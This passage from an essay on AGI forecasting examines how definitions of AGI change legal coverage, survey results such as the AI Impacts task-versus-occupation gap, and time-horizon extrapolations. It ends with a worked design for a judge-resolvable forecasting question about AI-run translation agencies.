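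| Ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Marcus and Brundage | A panel of judges | Marcus and Brundage, if both agree |

The bet is the best arrangement, although it involves the least money. The two bettors want opposite verdicts, so neither can loosen or tighten the standard alone, and someone else decides the outcome. OpenAI holds all three roles for its research intern, so it could meet its deadline by changing the definition.

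Governments that borrow a definition of AGI may also lose control over which systems their laws cover. Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a public institution's ability to contest an imported threshold, certify systems against it and revise it accountably. If a country banned AGI from deciding asylum claims but left the definition to developers, a developer could escape the ban by never calling its model AGI, however capable it was. If the law instead named a test, a public body to run it and a yearly date for revising it, the ban would cover any model that passed, whatever its developer called it.

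Lawmakers can also usually avoid the term "AGI" by writing rules about particular dangers. OpenAI delayed Astra's release for extra safety testing because the model could break into computer systems, and Axios reports that it was the first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Nobody first had to decide whether Astra was AGI. Contracts and laws that do use the term need somebody to define it.

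### How forecasts change with the definition

A 2023 survey by AI Impacts provides the clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts. Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable by the same standard, and the median date was 2116.

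An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. The forecast date for machines that can do every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for machines that can do every task, but it was 69 years later.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Many respondents may have thought of it that way, but both questions told them to think about feasibility, not adoption. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, with researchers directing and checking it.)

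A better explanation is that the two questions bring different things to mind. "Every task" suggests a list of separate pieces of work, such as translating a page or reading a scan, and a researcher who has watched machines learn many of these can imagine them learning the rest. "All occupations" suggests people, including surgeons, head teachers and prime ministers, who have to win trust and take responsibility. Before asking about all occupations, the survey also asked respondents about particular ones and had them name one that would be among the last to be automated. They may have given a late date because they had just been thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate.

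Wording alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same definition in different ways can move answers by 10 to 15 years, at most about a fifth of the gap. Respondents may also believe that a job contains more than its listed tasks, as earlier research on work suggests. In that case, they gave too early a date for "every task", because a complete list would include noticing problems and dealing with other people.

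The answers were also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved 13 years earlier for AI being able to do every task and 48 years earlier for full automation. A change as large as the second in one year means the earlier forecast of full automation wasn't a firm belief.

In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Other forecasts use different definitions.

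| What has to happen | Who made the forecast | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system scores at least 95% on the AGI Score | Khoja, 2025 | End of 2028 |
| AGI, under various definitions | Prediction markets and models based on computing power | 2030s |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

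The table exaggerates the effect of definitions, because the forecasters were different people who had seen different models. Only the two answers from 2023 come from the same survey. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions cause only some of the disagreement, since people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

Holding the trend fixed isolates the effect of the definition. Suppose an agent could complete 16-hour software tasks with 50% reliability in May 2026, and this time horizon doubles every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025. Suppose its horizon at 80% reliability is always one-fifth as long. The year it reaches a milestone then depends on the task length and reliability the milestone requires.

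| Length of the work for a person | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | 2028 | 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 2030 | 2031 |

Going from 16 hours to a month's work is a tenfold increase, which takes 3.3 doublings, or 23 months. A year's work at 80% success takes 9.3 doublings, or 65 months. Changing the definition therefore moves the date by three and a half years, even with the same trend. If the horizon doubled every four months instead of every seven, the same four milestones would fall between mid-2027 and mid-2029. The trend and the definition matter about equally here, and two people who argue about "AGI by 2030" may not know whether they disagree about the trend or the definition.

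These dates apply only to work that resembles the test. Wiblin, in a podcast overview recorded in July 2026, calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Forecasts for tasks and for jobs should converge if agents become as good at messy work as they are at tests, but otherwise they could stay decades apart.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

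In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated AI the most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed that by July. AI experts also expected too little, but came closer, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

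It would be reasonable to move the survey's 2047 date earlier, since AI experts have underestimated how quickly models would improve. It is much less clear what to do about the 2116 date for full automation. Todd scored forecasts of figures that were known within 18 months, such as test results and revenue. Errors in those forecasts aren't a good guide to errors in predicting when the work of surgeons and head teachers will be automated, and nobody has yet scored a forecast of full automation.

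Bold predictions by individuals have often been wrong in the other direction. *2025 in AI predictions*, which checks predictions about that year, includes an OpenAI researcher's 60% chance that one of the company's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, produced with a later model, in September 2026, a little over eight months after the deadline. His prediction was still much closer than most people's would have been.

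Two more predictions from the same list show why definitions matter when scoring forecasts. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" by 2025. The verdict was "mostly false", with a note that uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin predicted AGI by the end of 2025, but defined it as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. The verdict was "false". Taelin's definition is far too narrow for AGI, but it made his prediction easy to judge.

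The best forecasting questions specify the evidence that will settle them. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives a 90% probability that by the end of March 2027 agents will be able to succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR's evaluation, or a similar public one, would settle the question. The best agents had probably passed eight hours by May 2026, when they were already near the 16-hour limit of METR's measurements. Khoja also asks whether AI will be able to make a high-quality video game from a single prompt by the end of 2027. That task is closer to paid work, but critics disagree about quality, so two honest judges could give different answers.

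### A question that a judge could settle

The question "Will AI be able to do the work of an organisation by 2030?" has the same problem as Musk's prediction. A forecaster who answers yes could be judged right because of an automated vending machine, or wrong because AI can't run a navy. The table below turns the trial of translation agencies described earlier into a question with exact terms.

| What the question has to fix | Wording |
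|---|---|
| Main question | Will AI-run translation agencies match agencies run by people in a two-year trial that ends by 31 December 2030? |
| Tasks | Everything a new agency has to do, including finding customers, quoting, translating, checking, invoicing, filing tax returns and settling complaints |
| Comparison | 50 AI-run agencies and 50 run by experienced managers, each starting with $200,000; the organisers publish all 100 names before the trial |
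| Supervision | For each AI-run agency, people may spend up to two hours a month on it, only to sign what the law requires a person to sign, and must log that time |
| Cost | Each agency pays for its own staff, computing at list prices, refunds and damages |
| Pass mark | At the end, no more than six fewer AI-run agencies are still solvent, and translators who don't know the source rate their work as good or better in at least half of 500 paired samples |
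| Judge | Three people with no stake in an AI company, one chosen by each side of the bet and the third by those two; they rule by 31 March 2031 |

Some of these numbers affect the verdict more than they seem to. Suppose AI-run and human-run agencies both have a 70% chance of surviving for two years. If the rule required at least as many solvent AI-run agencies as human-run ones, the AI would fail about 46% of the time by chance. Allowing six fewer AI-run agencies reduces this to about 8%, but an AI whose agencies had only a 50% chance of surviving would then satisfy the solvency rule about 23% of the time. The organisers could reduce both errors by including more agencies, but this would cost more.

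The supervision limit probably affects the forecast most. At two hours a month, nobody can step in when the AI offers a ruinous discount or loses its largest customer. At 40 hours a month, a capable part-time manager could prevent many such failures, and the forecast would be about whether AI can replace a firm's staff while a person runs the firm. A forecaster could reasonably give the 40-hour version a much higher probability.

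The organisers also have to decide what happens if nobody holds the trial. If they count that as a "no", the forecast partly measures whether somebody will spend $20 million on starting capital for 100 translation agencies, which has little to do with AI. Cancelling the bet and returning the stakes would be better. The trial would have to begin by the end of 2028, so forecasters would know two years in advance whether they would get an answer.
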